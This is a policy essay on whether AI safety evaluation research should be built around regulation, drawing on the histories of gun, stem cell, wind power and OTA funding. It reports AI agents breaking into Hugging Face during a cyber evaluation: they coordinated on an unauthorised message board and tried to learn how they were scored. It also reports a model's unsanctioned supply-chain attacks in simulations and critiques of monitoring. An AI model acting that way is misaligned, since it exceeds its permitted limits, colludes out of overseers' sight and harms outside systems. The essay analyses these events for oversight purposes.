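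Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

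That result is useful to a government because it identifies a weakness in safeguards that developers could fix. It also came from a slow and fairly stable partnership between Scale and the centre, announced in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The partnership continued through two changes to the centre's name. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

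The partnership was a cooperative research agreement. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but cannot pay its partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. A company that sells evaluations can treat those costs as an investment, while a small nonprofit would need a donor to cover them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could build similar tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cared about.

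DualChem also shows how open this kind of work can be. Scale announced the method and overall scores but is withholding the data so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. Other researchers can learn from the design but will find it hard to repeat the results. Fenkell expects the government to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions, but the government is not obliged to act on them.

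### Research that security agencies leave out

Misalignment research studies whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A benchmark of cyber ability can show that a model can break into a network when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A model with modest hacking skills and a strong tendency to evade its instructions could therefore stay below the order's threshold.

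A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 partly makes up for this lost demand. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency that wants to buy such a system has reason to pay for research on control. The memorandum also allows for joint testing and research with industry. But it concerns systems the government uses, so it gives officials no reason to study how a model behaves for other users.

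OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the main government body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This would create official demand for research on loss of control. OpenAI combined this with a proposal to write several state AI laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Evaluators could then lose the audits required in Illinois unless the federal version kept them.

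The June order creates no demand for research on bias. The largest government demand for that work is probably in Europe, where duties on hiring tools and similar systems begin in December 2027. The research the order does call for is a poor fit for academics in any field who need to publish. They may need security clearances to do it, and even with clearance they may never learn whether an agency used their work.

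### Reviews that developers invite

Developers have asked for outside help though no law required them to, partly because it makes their claims more credible and partly because outsiders find flaws. Their system cards already include results from UK AISI, and evaluators such as METR and SecureBio have tested recent models. After the June episode, Anthropic promised the government more help with models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. It would provide early access to the models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and contribute computing power. Anthropic did not offer these resources to independent evaluators.

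Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone can find out about it

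Scoring the first criterion requires trying the same task on weaker models, as Anthropic did with the Amazon report. Evaluators could do much of that work, and an agreed scale would give officials a better basis for decisions like the one in June. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so outsiders would need to check that they had not set the threshold too high.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) covers a subject that the government's order neglects. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently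 ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An evaluator without that access would probably have reached a more favourable conclusion. METR's reason for accepting the low estimate will become less reassuring as models improve. The review therefore creates a clear need for further work, which METR can do only if Anthropic keeps giving it access.

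OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. This makes evaluations a regular part of decisions about models, including those the public has not seen. However, OpenAI wrote the requirement and can change it. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to test its containment continually, so AI systems and the company's own employees will meet some of the new demand.

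In the United States, a developer can refuse an independent evaluator's request to test a model. It can also limit testing time, withhold its internal records or a version without safeguards, use a contract to object to publication, and release the model whatever the evaluator recommends. It has less freedom with governments. The European Commission can require access, California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department can restrict a model through export controls. A rule can supply access, money and a user who must act on the advice. Developers that seek evaluations voluntarily provide access most readily. They less often provide money to evaluators that want to remain independent; METR, for example, does not accept payment from AI companies. The developer itself decides whether to act on the advice, and may do so only when it is convenient.

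### Investigations and lawsuits after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* the following month. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

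These findings concern the agents' motives and cooperation, which a benchmark of hacking skill would not have revealed. They also helped ease a shortage of public information. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, complained that OpenAI and others were still releasing details weeks after the incident, which left the public with little basis for an informed opinion.

An incident can create demand quickly because a company, its customers and the government all need to know what happened. That demand is hard to plan for, and it may fade once the problem is fixed. Investigators also need logs that usually belong to the developer. An evaluator that relied on incidents for income would have little money in quiet years, when it should be building tests to prevent the next incident.

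Courts may provide steadier demand for safety research. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack, which the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). To decide whether the attack was foreseeable, a court may have to consider what OpenAI's tests had shown and what better tests would have found. Both sides would then have reason to pay evaluation experts, and the court could order OpenAI to disclose relevant records.

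A lawsuit can therefore provide safety research with money, access and a user with authority, but only for one dispute and after the damage is done. A case may take years, the judge may keep sensitive records sealed, and a settlement could end it before anyone decides what counts as adequate testing. The risk of being sued might also discourage a company from commissioning a candid evaluation that a prosecutor could later use against it. But it could encourage independent audits, because under California's SB 813, from January 2027, a developer with sound safeguards could use one in its defence.

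## How other research fields fared when political support was withdrawn

The oldest AI reversal, the veto of SB 1047, happened only a little over two years ago, so its lasting effects on research are hard to judge. Some older American cases have a longer record. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and cut federal support for research on gun injuries in 1996. President George W. Bush limited funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001. Congress also let a tax credit for wind power lapse several times. Building wind farms is a good example of demand that stops and restarts by law, though it is not research.

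### Firearm injury research after the Dickey Amendment

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, led federal research on gun injuries. The number of researchers committed to the subject rose from about a dozen in the late 1980s to 25 or 30 by the mid-1990s, according to Claims Journal's *Gun Lobby Limits Firearms-Related Violence Research* (2015).

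In 1996 Congress moved the $2.6 million that CDC had budgeted for firearm research to traumatic brain injury. It also passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred CDC from using injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not prohibit research, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* points out. But CDC officials knew that their injury centre was politically vulnerable and interpreted the amendment cautiously, according to Medical Xpress' *Gun violence researchers becoming an endangered species?* (2015). Federal spending on firearm research averaged less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015, The Trace (2024) reports.

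Publications on gun violence fell much less than funding. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) measured American papers on gun violence as a share of all papers in related fields, and used a statistical method to find the years when the trend changed. The share grew by 17.8 per cent a year from 1984 to 1996, then showed no clear trend until 2002. From 2002 to 2011 it fell by 8.4 per cent a year, a total loss of a little over half, and then grew by about 20 per cent a year until 2018.

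An earlier count they cite found that the number of gun research papers stayed level from 1999 to 2012. Their share of all papers fell because the rest of science grew. Moms Demand Action, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, publicised a 64 per cent decrease in gun violence research after 1996, but that figure probably also describes a share of all papers.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to the amendment. The share began to fall six years after Congress acted, perhaps because researchers were still publishing the results of earlier grants. It began to recover about nine years before Congress restored the money. Chien and colleagues also had no comparison field to show what would have happened without the amendment.

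*Firearm Injury and Violence Research Articles in Health Sciences by Funding Status* (Gurrey, 2020) examined who paid for the gun research that continued. Gurrey found 812 papers in health science journals from 2000 to 2019, with a low of 11 in 2008 and a high of 162 in 2019. Of the 453 that declared funding, about half named a federal grant and about half a philanthropic one, with some naming both. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago supported 124 of them. Researchers also seem to have used federal grants on related subjects, such as suicide and mental health, to pay for gun studies. But the proportion of papers with declared funding fell from 87.5 per cent in 2000 to 55.6 per cent in 2019. Gurrey's count excludes criminology journals, and one grant may have funded several papers.

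The loss of researchers is harder to measure. Wintemute (2013), in *Responding to the Crisis of Firearm Violence in the United States*, estimated that no more than a dozen active, experienced investigators still focused mainly on firearm violence. That is less than half the number estimated for the mid-1990s, although the two estimates may define a gun researcher differently. Wintemute, an emergency doctor in California, had spent more than $1 million of his own money to keep projects going. Frederick Rivara, an epidemiologist, told Good Morning America that his group had stopped studying firearm injuries. Others never entered the field. A young researcher in Milwaukee told the Associated Press in 2015 that gun research would be "a dead end".

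Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, mapped who had trained whom. Wiebe counted 17 researchers who started new lines of training in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s, so newcomers kept arriving. But only 35 per cent of the researchers they trained had gone on to train someone else. Wiebe probably missed many people who left early, because the search began with prominent names and worked outwards through their co-authors.

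Congress clarified in 2018 that CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and gave CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $25 million for this research in fiscal year 2020. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, give figures for five agencies that add up to about $54 million a year from 2020 to 2022. (Their text gives a total of $536,600, apparently a units error.) They call the support "precarious" because of recent proposals to end it.

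After funding resumed, Wintemute expected it to take another five to ten years to have enough experienced researchers. The long gap in funding had also left a "disordered and highly segmented" collection of data, according to a description quoted in *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. New grants can pay for better future records, but they cannot recover data that nobody recorded in the 2000s.

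### Embryonic stem cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, using a method that destroys the embryos. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing human cell lines but not on new ones. States and private donors could still fund either.

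*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how much this policy reduced American research. It counts how many later papers by American authors, and how many by authors elsewhere, cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. It does the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that method in 1998, and the policy did not affect it. If American authors kept pace with the world on RNA interference but fell behind on stem cells, the difference is an estimate of the policy's effect.

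By this measure, American output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007.

The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely, but other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who used both federal and private money had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories, which was a heavy burden. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." Work with foreign partners held up better, and papers written jointly by American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

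State money came too late to start the recovery, which began in 2004. Eight states, including California, authorised funding, but New Jersey was the first to pay for research projects, in December 2005. Even in 2007, only a limited part of the approved money had reached researchers. California's support may have helped to sustain the recovery.

Furman and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty before it. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August 2001 can explain little of that year's decline. They attributed that decline to doubts about funding after the 2000 presidential election. Their result also depends on the comparison field. When they used other kinds of stem cell research instead of RNA interference, the decline was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison because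 scientists could easily move between the two kinds of stem cell work.

The policy was also only a partial withdrawal of support. It opened the first clear path to federal money for this research, which received about $24 million in 2005. The study therefore measures the effect of attaching unwelcome conditions to government money, a milder step than Congress took against gun research.

### Wind power and the tax credit

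In 1992 Congress created the production tax credit, which rewards wind farm owners for each unit of electricity they generate. The credit always had an end date, and Congress often renewed it late. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counts three expiries between 1999 and 2004, each followed by a retroactive renewal. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline, and installations fell the next year, by between 76 and 93 per cent according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy*.

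The wind tax credit lapsed for only a day or two at the start of 2013, but installations fell 92 per cent, from a record 13,131 megawatts in 2012 to 1,087 in 2013, according to industry figures in TriplePundit's *U.S. Wind Energy Could Double, But It’s Deja-vu All Over Again* (2014). Suppliers had slowed down months before the deadline because they expected the credit to end, and development took much of 2013 to resume. By the end of that year, 12,000 megawatts were under construction. But Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth* reports that companies added only 4,850 megawatts in 2014.

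These percentages overstate the lasting loss, because developers rushed to complete projects in 2012 that they might otherwise have finished in 2013. New capacity averaged about 7,100 megawatts a year over the two years. There is also no comparison group. MasterResource, a blog critical of wind subsidies, argues that energy prices and a separate programme of federal cash grants help explain the slump. Still, a similar fall after several expiries is good evidence that the credit had a large effect.

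Wind technology continued to improve. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the cost of wind power fell by more than 40 per cent over three years in the same period. Stop-start demand evidently did not destroy the industry's knowledge, although it led to job losses.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. By 1995 OTA had a budget of $22 million and about 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Its staff worked with outside consultants and held workshops. Each assessment was peer-reviewed and offered Congress several policy options. The public could read the finished reports, but every project began with a request from a congressional committee.

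The House first voted to give OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million to pay for it. House and Senate negotiators then agreed to end the office, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported, and it closed that September. Congress never repealed the law that established OTA, so the office still exists in law. The statute proposed for the American AI testing centre would likewise offer little protection if Congress stopped funding the centre.

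OTA's kind of work returned on a much smaller scale. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. OTA had produced nearly 750 reports of all kinds, more than 30 a year, though many were short background papers. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated office for technology assessment and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Physics Today notes that experts disagreed about whether GAO's work was as good as OTA's.

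The partial replacement also weakened the case for bringing OTA back. When Congress commissioned a study of its need for technical advice, the reviewers did not evaluate reopening the office, because GAO was already building up similar work. Proposals for a successor have continued, including *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center.

There seems to be no systematic study of where OTA's staff went, so the case offers little evidence on whether they kept using their skills. It offers more evidence on the effects of losing a user. A private organisation could have hired the same people and copied their methods, but no committees would have asked for its reports. Unlike the stem cell study, this history includes no estimate of what the office would have produced if it had stayed open.

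### Comparison with AI evaluation

The table compares the cases on four points that could affect how well a field survives a withdrawal.

| Case | Other funders | Where skills could go | Length of the gap | Change in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm injury research | Foundations, and federal grants on related subjects | Other research on injury and health | About 23 years | Gradual, but years of data were lost |
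| Stem cell research | Donors and companies, then states | Other stem cell work and foreign partnerships | Over seven years, with output recovering after about six | Newer cell lines became more useful than the approved ones |
| Wind power | Federal cash grants for a time | Little evidence | Days to months in law, but most of a year in practice in 2013 | Costs fell quickly |
| OTA | No replacement for Congress as its client | Little evidence | 31 years so far, with a small substitute from 2002 | New technologies needed assessment |
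| AI evaluation | Large donors, developers and other governments | AI companies, security work and other safety research | 16 months between the US orders; at least two years for audits | Very fast |

On funding, AI evaluation looks much more like stem cell research than gun research. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a restriction most successfully when their subject was exciting, other money was available and they disagreed with the reason for the policy. The first two conditions clearly hold for AI evaluation. If the pattern repeats, well-known groups with rich donors will recover first, and a new evaluator that had counted on income from compulsory audits may fare like the less wealthy universities.

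Transferable skills protect researchers more than they protect their field. Rivara could continue to study other injuries, but gun research lost his group's work. Someone who can test AI agents has even better alternatives, including a job at the company whose models need testing. The work may then continue inside the company, where outsiders are less likely to see the results.

A short gap in political support can do damage if people expect it to be long. Wind suppliers slowed down before the federal tax credit for wind power expired, and they could not restart immediately when Congress renewed it. Wind developers could still reasonably wait for the next renewal because Congress had renewed the credit repeatedly, but AI safety evaluators have no such history to rely on.

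These comparisons are weakest on the pace of change. A six-year recovery may be tolerable in biology, but developers could replace several generations of AI models in that time. Rapid change does make a gap less harmful in one way, because many old tests would have become useless anyway. But an evaluator who stops work may also miss the chance to measure a model before its developer replaces it. The stem cell case is a closer parallel on access to research material. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the lines approved in 2001, so federally funded scientists had to work with inferior material. Evaluators who can test only public models face a similar problem when developers use stronger ones internally.

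Private funding is also far larger in AI. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 were about 60 times the $2.6 million that Congress took from gun research, before adjusting for inflation. AI safety research is therefore much less likely to collapse for lack of money. But AI companies that fund evaluators are paying them to judge the companies' own products, which Harvard's stem cell donors were not doing.

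Neither of the older fields depended on companies for access the way AI evaluation does. Gun researchers lacked good data, but they could study death records and run surveys without a manufacturer's permission. Stem cell scientists could create new cell lines once they had private money.

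## Whether and how to build research on regulatory demand

The reversals since 2024 suggest an argument against planning safety research around rules:

1. Research fitted to a particular rule is of little use without that rule.
2. Governments can easily reverse such rules.
3. Researchers cannot switch quickly to other work.
4. A research programme should therefore not rely on a rule.

### How much research loses its value with a rule

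The reporting scheme under Executive Order 14110 is the best example of work that lost its value, because the duty to report no longer exists. But most of the tests and guidance from that period are still usable. Evaluators can apply NIST's draft guide to misuse risk, and Scale's DualChem benchmark came out of a partnership that continued while the American centre changed its name twice. Parts of SB 1047's audit clause even reappeared in the Illinois law.

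However, a test that survives the loss of a rule can still become much less useful. An evaluation does the most good when an official has to act on it or the public can read it, and CAISI's unpublished assessments give little assurance that either will happen. Losing a rule therefore seems to reduce the influence of research more often than it damages the methods.

### How easily governments reverse rules

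A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Thrower (2017) notes in *To Revoke or Not Revoke* how easily later administrations can change such orders. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how long executive orders last, counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year. Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017.

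Presidents have left about three-quarters of all executive orders unrevoked. That average is a poor guide to whether a contested order on a new subject will survive, because many orders deal with routine business. The number of revocations can also mislead, because a single Reagan order in 1986 cancelled more than 360 earlier ones, most of which had already served their purpose.

Agencies are less permanent than people tend to assume. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 62 per cent of American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. In November 2024, two days after the presidential election, the Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope or abolish it with a simple decision. The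 department changed the institute's scope seven months later.

Laws are harder to undo than executive orders, and there is usually more warning before they change. The EU took eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, while Executive Order 14110 was revoked in a day. The Illinois audit law looks fairly safe from repeal by the state legislature, since it passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk, but Congress could override it.

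The Illinois law also lets a developer meet its duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as substantially equivalent, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An Illinois audit could then come to depend on federal guidance, which a later administration can rewrite without a vote, although the state agency could presumably withdraw its designation.

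Supporters of regulation can reply that governments also undo these reversals, as President Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models shows. But that order called for a narrower range of research, so an evaluator who had waited for government demand to return might have found that the government now wanted different work.

### How quickly researchers can switch

Changing tools can be quick. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, for three months and then gave up its own framework. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. But Apollo is only one organisation, and it wanted the change. Finding a new subject or customer usually takes longer. An expert on bias in hiring tools can't easily start testing cyberattacks for an intelligence agency, and may need a security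 clearance even after learning how.

How hard it is to switch also depends on who has to do it. A skilled researcher can find other work, as some gun researchers did when they moved to studying other kinds of injury. A small firm set up to do the audits one law requires still has rent and salaries to pay if that law fails.

These premises are a good reason not to rely on a single rule that is easy to reverse, especially when the work would be hard to reuse. They do not rule out planning for regulation, because a programme may gain enough from a rule that lasts to justify the risk of reversal.

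### The case for planning around rules

A developer pays for its tests and for any delay they cause, while other people bear much of the harm if its model is unsafe. A developer that follows its own interests will therefore tend to ask for too little testing. OpenAI's head of global affairs conceded part of this in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risks, and that voluntary commitments were not enough given the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. The admission is somewhat more credible because the rules he asked for would bind his own company. But OpenAI also had something to gain, since it prefers federal requirements for technical assessments to separate state ones.

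Developers invited more outside scrutiny in 2026 than American law required, but they could change their minds. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that technology companies spent 2023 calling themselves firmly "pro-regulation", and treats their later conduct as proof of fickleness. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had previously not endorsed. A company that came to support regulation for that reason could withdraw its support if rules began to cost it more.

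Another reason to plan for rules is that they need people and methods to carry them out. The missing European standards helped delay the high-risk duties. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. California will restrict the field further from 1 January 2029, when only those on a new state registry may carry out the audits its law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

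Opponents can also use unfinished methods as an argument against a rule. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. If researchers wait for a law before developing methods, they help make that objection true.

Some people in AI safety think the main shortage is of political will rather than research. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post by the head of a think tank, argues that the priority is to make policymakers recognise the danger. The author admits to having "skin in this game", since the think tank does this work. Under the heading *Best practices already exist*, the post quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who once expected the problem of misaligned AI to need some brilliant fundamental insight and now feels that people know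 a list of 40 things to do.

The post is right about simpler measures. Governments could have required developers to publish their test results in 2024, and a governor's veto stopped SB 1047. But political will alone would not have settled whether a particular model is safe. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods in October 2026 concerned a problem that needs research, and passing a law tomorrow would not get it solved by the law's deadline.

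### Policy windows

The remaining argument for early work is about timing. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that usually run separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet. Kingdon called this a policy window, and such windows tend to close quickly.

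gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, applies this account to AI crises. The essay draws the lesson that organisations gain influence over new laws by refining their proposals in advance and by having the relationships to get a quick hearing. On this view, work done while nobody wants it is a form of stock that researchers can use later.

Kingdon's account also helps explain the failures of 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* observes that the window opened in 2022, before most truly harmful capabilities had appeared. Legislators had proposals and public interest, but they were trying to regulate capabilities that did not yet exist. By the summer of 2026, they could point to Mythos's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face.

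California fits the theory well. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked outside experts to help the state develop safeguards (California Governor's Office, 2024). Their report came out in 2025, and SB 53 built on its recommendations, according to the Office of the Governor of California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says SB 813 enacts another of the report's main proposals. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, he cited "recent incidents" (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The experts had finished their work more than a year before those incidents made it urgent.

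The link to a crisis is weaker in Illinois. Legislators sent the audit bill to the governor on 26 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't explain the bill's passage. Mythos may have influenced them, but they also had laws in California and New York to copy.

The federal response in June shows that a policy window does not necessarily favour evaluators. When officials became alarmed about Fable 5, they turned to export controls. As Kingdon would expect, they had a solution ready, but it did not come from the people who had spent years designing tests. An evaluator with a good method and no contacts at the Commerce Department would have had little chance to offer it in the three days between the model's release and the letter. It also matters which risks cause the alarm, and *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that Fable 5 opened a brief window while policymakers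 were still worried about the wrong ones.

A test in Congress is still under way. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised people who want an AI law to prepare for the period right after the midterm elections and pass something before the primaries end that opportunity. In early December 2026 that period had just begun, and the FRONTIER Act had not passed.

Kingdon's account explains events better than it predicts them. A policy window is easy to identify once a law has passed, and nobody has counted the AI proposals that specialists carefully prepared but no legislature took up. California's experience supports doing some work in advance, but it doesn't show how much a research programme should do.

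### A worked example

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the odds. Suppose a team has the money to build one test suite. It could fit the suite closely to a proposed law, in which case the suite would be worth 10 if the law holds and 1 if it doesn't. Or it could build a general suite, worth 6 if the law holds and 4 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the law holds, the expected values are:

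- Specific suite: 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*
- General suite: 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p*

The specific suite is better when 1 + 9*p* is greater than 4 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At even odds the specific suite is worth 5.5 and the general one 5. A small team might still choose the general suite, because a result worth only 1 could put it out of business. A large donor that supports many teams can take more of these risks.

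If the team could adapt the specific suite after a reversal, raising its value from 1 to 3, the law would need only a 20 per cent chance of holding for the specific suite to be the better choice.

Having several users can help in the same way. Suppose each law has a 40 per cent chance of holding, slightly too low to justify a specific suite for one state. Now suppose several states pass similar laws, and the suite keeps its full value of 10 as long as at least one law holds. The table gives the chance of that under three assumptions. In the middle column, Congress has a 30 per cent chance of overriding all the laws at once. If it doesn't, each law holds or falls independently. Each law's overall chance of holding is still 40 per cent.

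| Number of states | Laws independent | Congress may override all | Laws stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 40% |

If the laws survive or fail independently, a second state is enough to make the specific suite clearly better. If they all survive or all fail together, extra states add nothing. In the middle column, extra states help, but no number of them can raise the chance above 70 per cent.

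The American states are probably closest to the middle column. Latham & Watkins describe the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws as materially identical, so the same research could serve all three. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. But the similarity of the laws also makes it easier for Congress to replace all three with one of its own.

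Countries can also change direction together. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI institute and the European Commission announced the withdrawal of its AI liability proposal, while the new American administration was reviewing the old one's policies. A year later, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force wrote that only four of the task force's 30 members focused on safety, and saw the same pattern around the world. The reversals were not uniform, though, since the EU kept its duties on general-purpose models. An evaluator with users in both Europe and America was safer than one with users only in America, but less safe than it would have been if policy in the two places changed independently.

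### Laws, funders and countries

A statutory mandate protects an agency from a department head who wants to abolish it, but it doesn't guarantee funding, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. H.R. 9363 would still leave the American testing centre's budget to yearly votes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the centre's funding "precarious". The memo proposes a larger body with a five-year authorisation, a multi-year appropriation, and an independent review after three years. It estimates running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year, at least six times the centre's budget at the time.

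Supporters of a statute may need years to pass it and may have to make concessions, such as the limits on state law that came with the federal audit bills. A statute can also preserve a mistake. All three state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and legislators may have to amend each of them now that strong models can be trained with fewer.

An agency also needs people who will defend it. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, while the Office of Technology Assessment and two transport regulators did not. The article partly credits a vibrant network of supporters around the arts agency. Four cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the American testing centre's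 best protection may be the companies, universities and evaluators that use its work. Halting its public reports weakens that protection because outsiders have less to defend.

Having several funders protects salaries if the funders do not all draw on the same fortune or change their minds at the same time. But the programme has to write more applications and reports, and it may drift towards subjects that all its funders find acceptable.

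Having users in several countries can also duplicate work. If each government keeps its tools to itself, a team that works for two of them, as SecureBio has done, may have to build nearly the same test twice, much as stem cell scientists had to keep separate laboratories.

### Inspect and other open tools

The British institute released Inspect in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests of abilities such as coding and reasoning. According to the institute, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, METR has built its own testing platform on it, and institutions in other governments also use it.

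The institute has an interest in making its software sound successful, but Apollo's decision to abandon its own framework is good evidence of Inspect's value, since organisations rarely replace a working system without a strong reason. Apollo said it would have needed months to build some of Inspect's features, including secure sandboxes, which are closed environments where a model can act without affecting outside systems.

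Inspect is well protected against a change of policy because it was released openly. It came out when the institute still had "safety" in its name and has kept growing since. If the British government lost interest, anyone with a copy of the code could keep using it, and METR's engineers already know how to improve it. The institute's Engineering Playbook also protects knowledge that evaluators seldom write down, such as how to contain untrusted code and manage many calls to developers' models.

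Somebody still has to pay for maintenance, and an error in a shared tool can affect many evaluators' results. Openness also works less well for tests than for software, because developers can train their models on published questions. And free software does not give evaluators access to unreleased models.

### Tests that developers want anyway

An evaluator can also concentrate on work that developers would want even without a law. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would develop industry standards "with or without government support", starting with ways to monitor how models behave. Evaluators who can check whether monitoring works are therefore likely to have customers whatever Congress does.

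The disadvantage of selling evaluations to developers is that they choose the questions, and they have little reason to pay for a test that might delay a release. Working closely with developers could also disqualify an evaluator from later audits, because the Illinois law forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. For example, an evaluator that accepted shares in an AI company as payment could stay in business until audits became compulsory, then be barred from auditing that company.

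### Describing safety work as security

Safety researchers can often describe their work as security without changing much of it. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests for models that act against their instructions. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software components that other programs depend on. The institute also published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. Both reports are research on loss of control that fits easily under the institute's new name.

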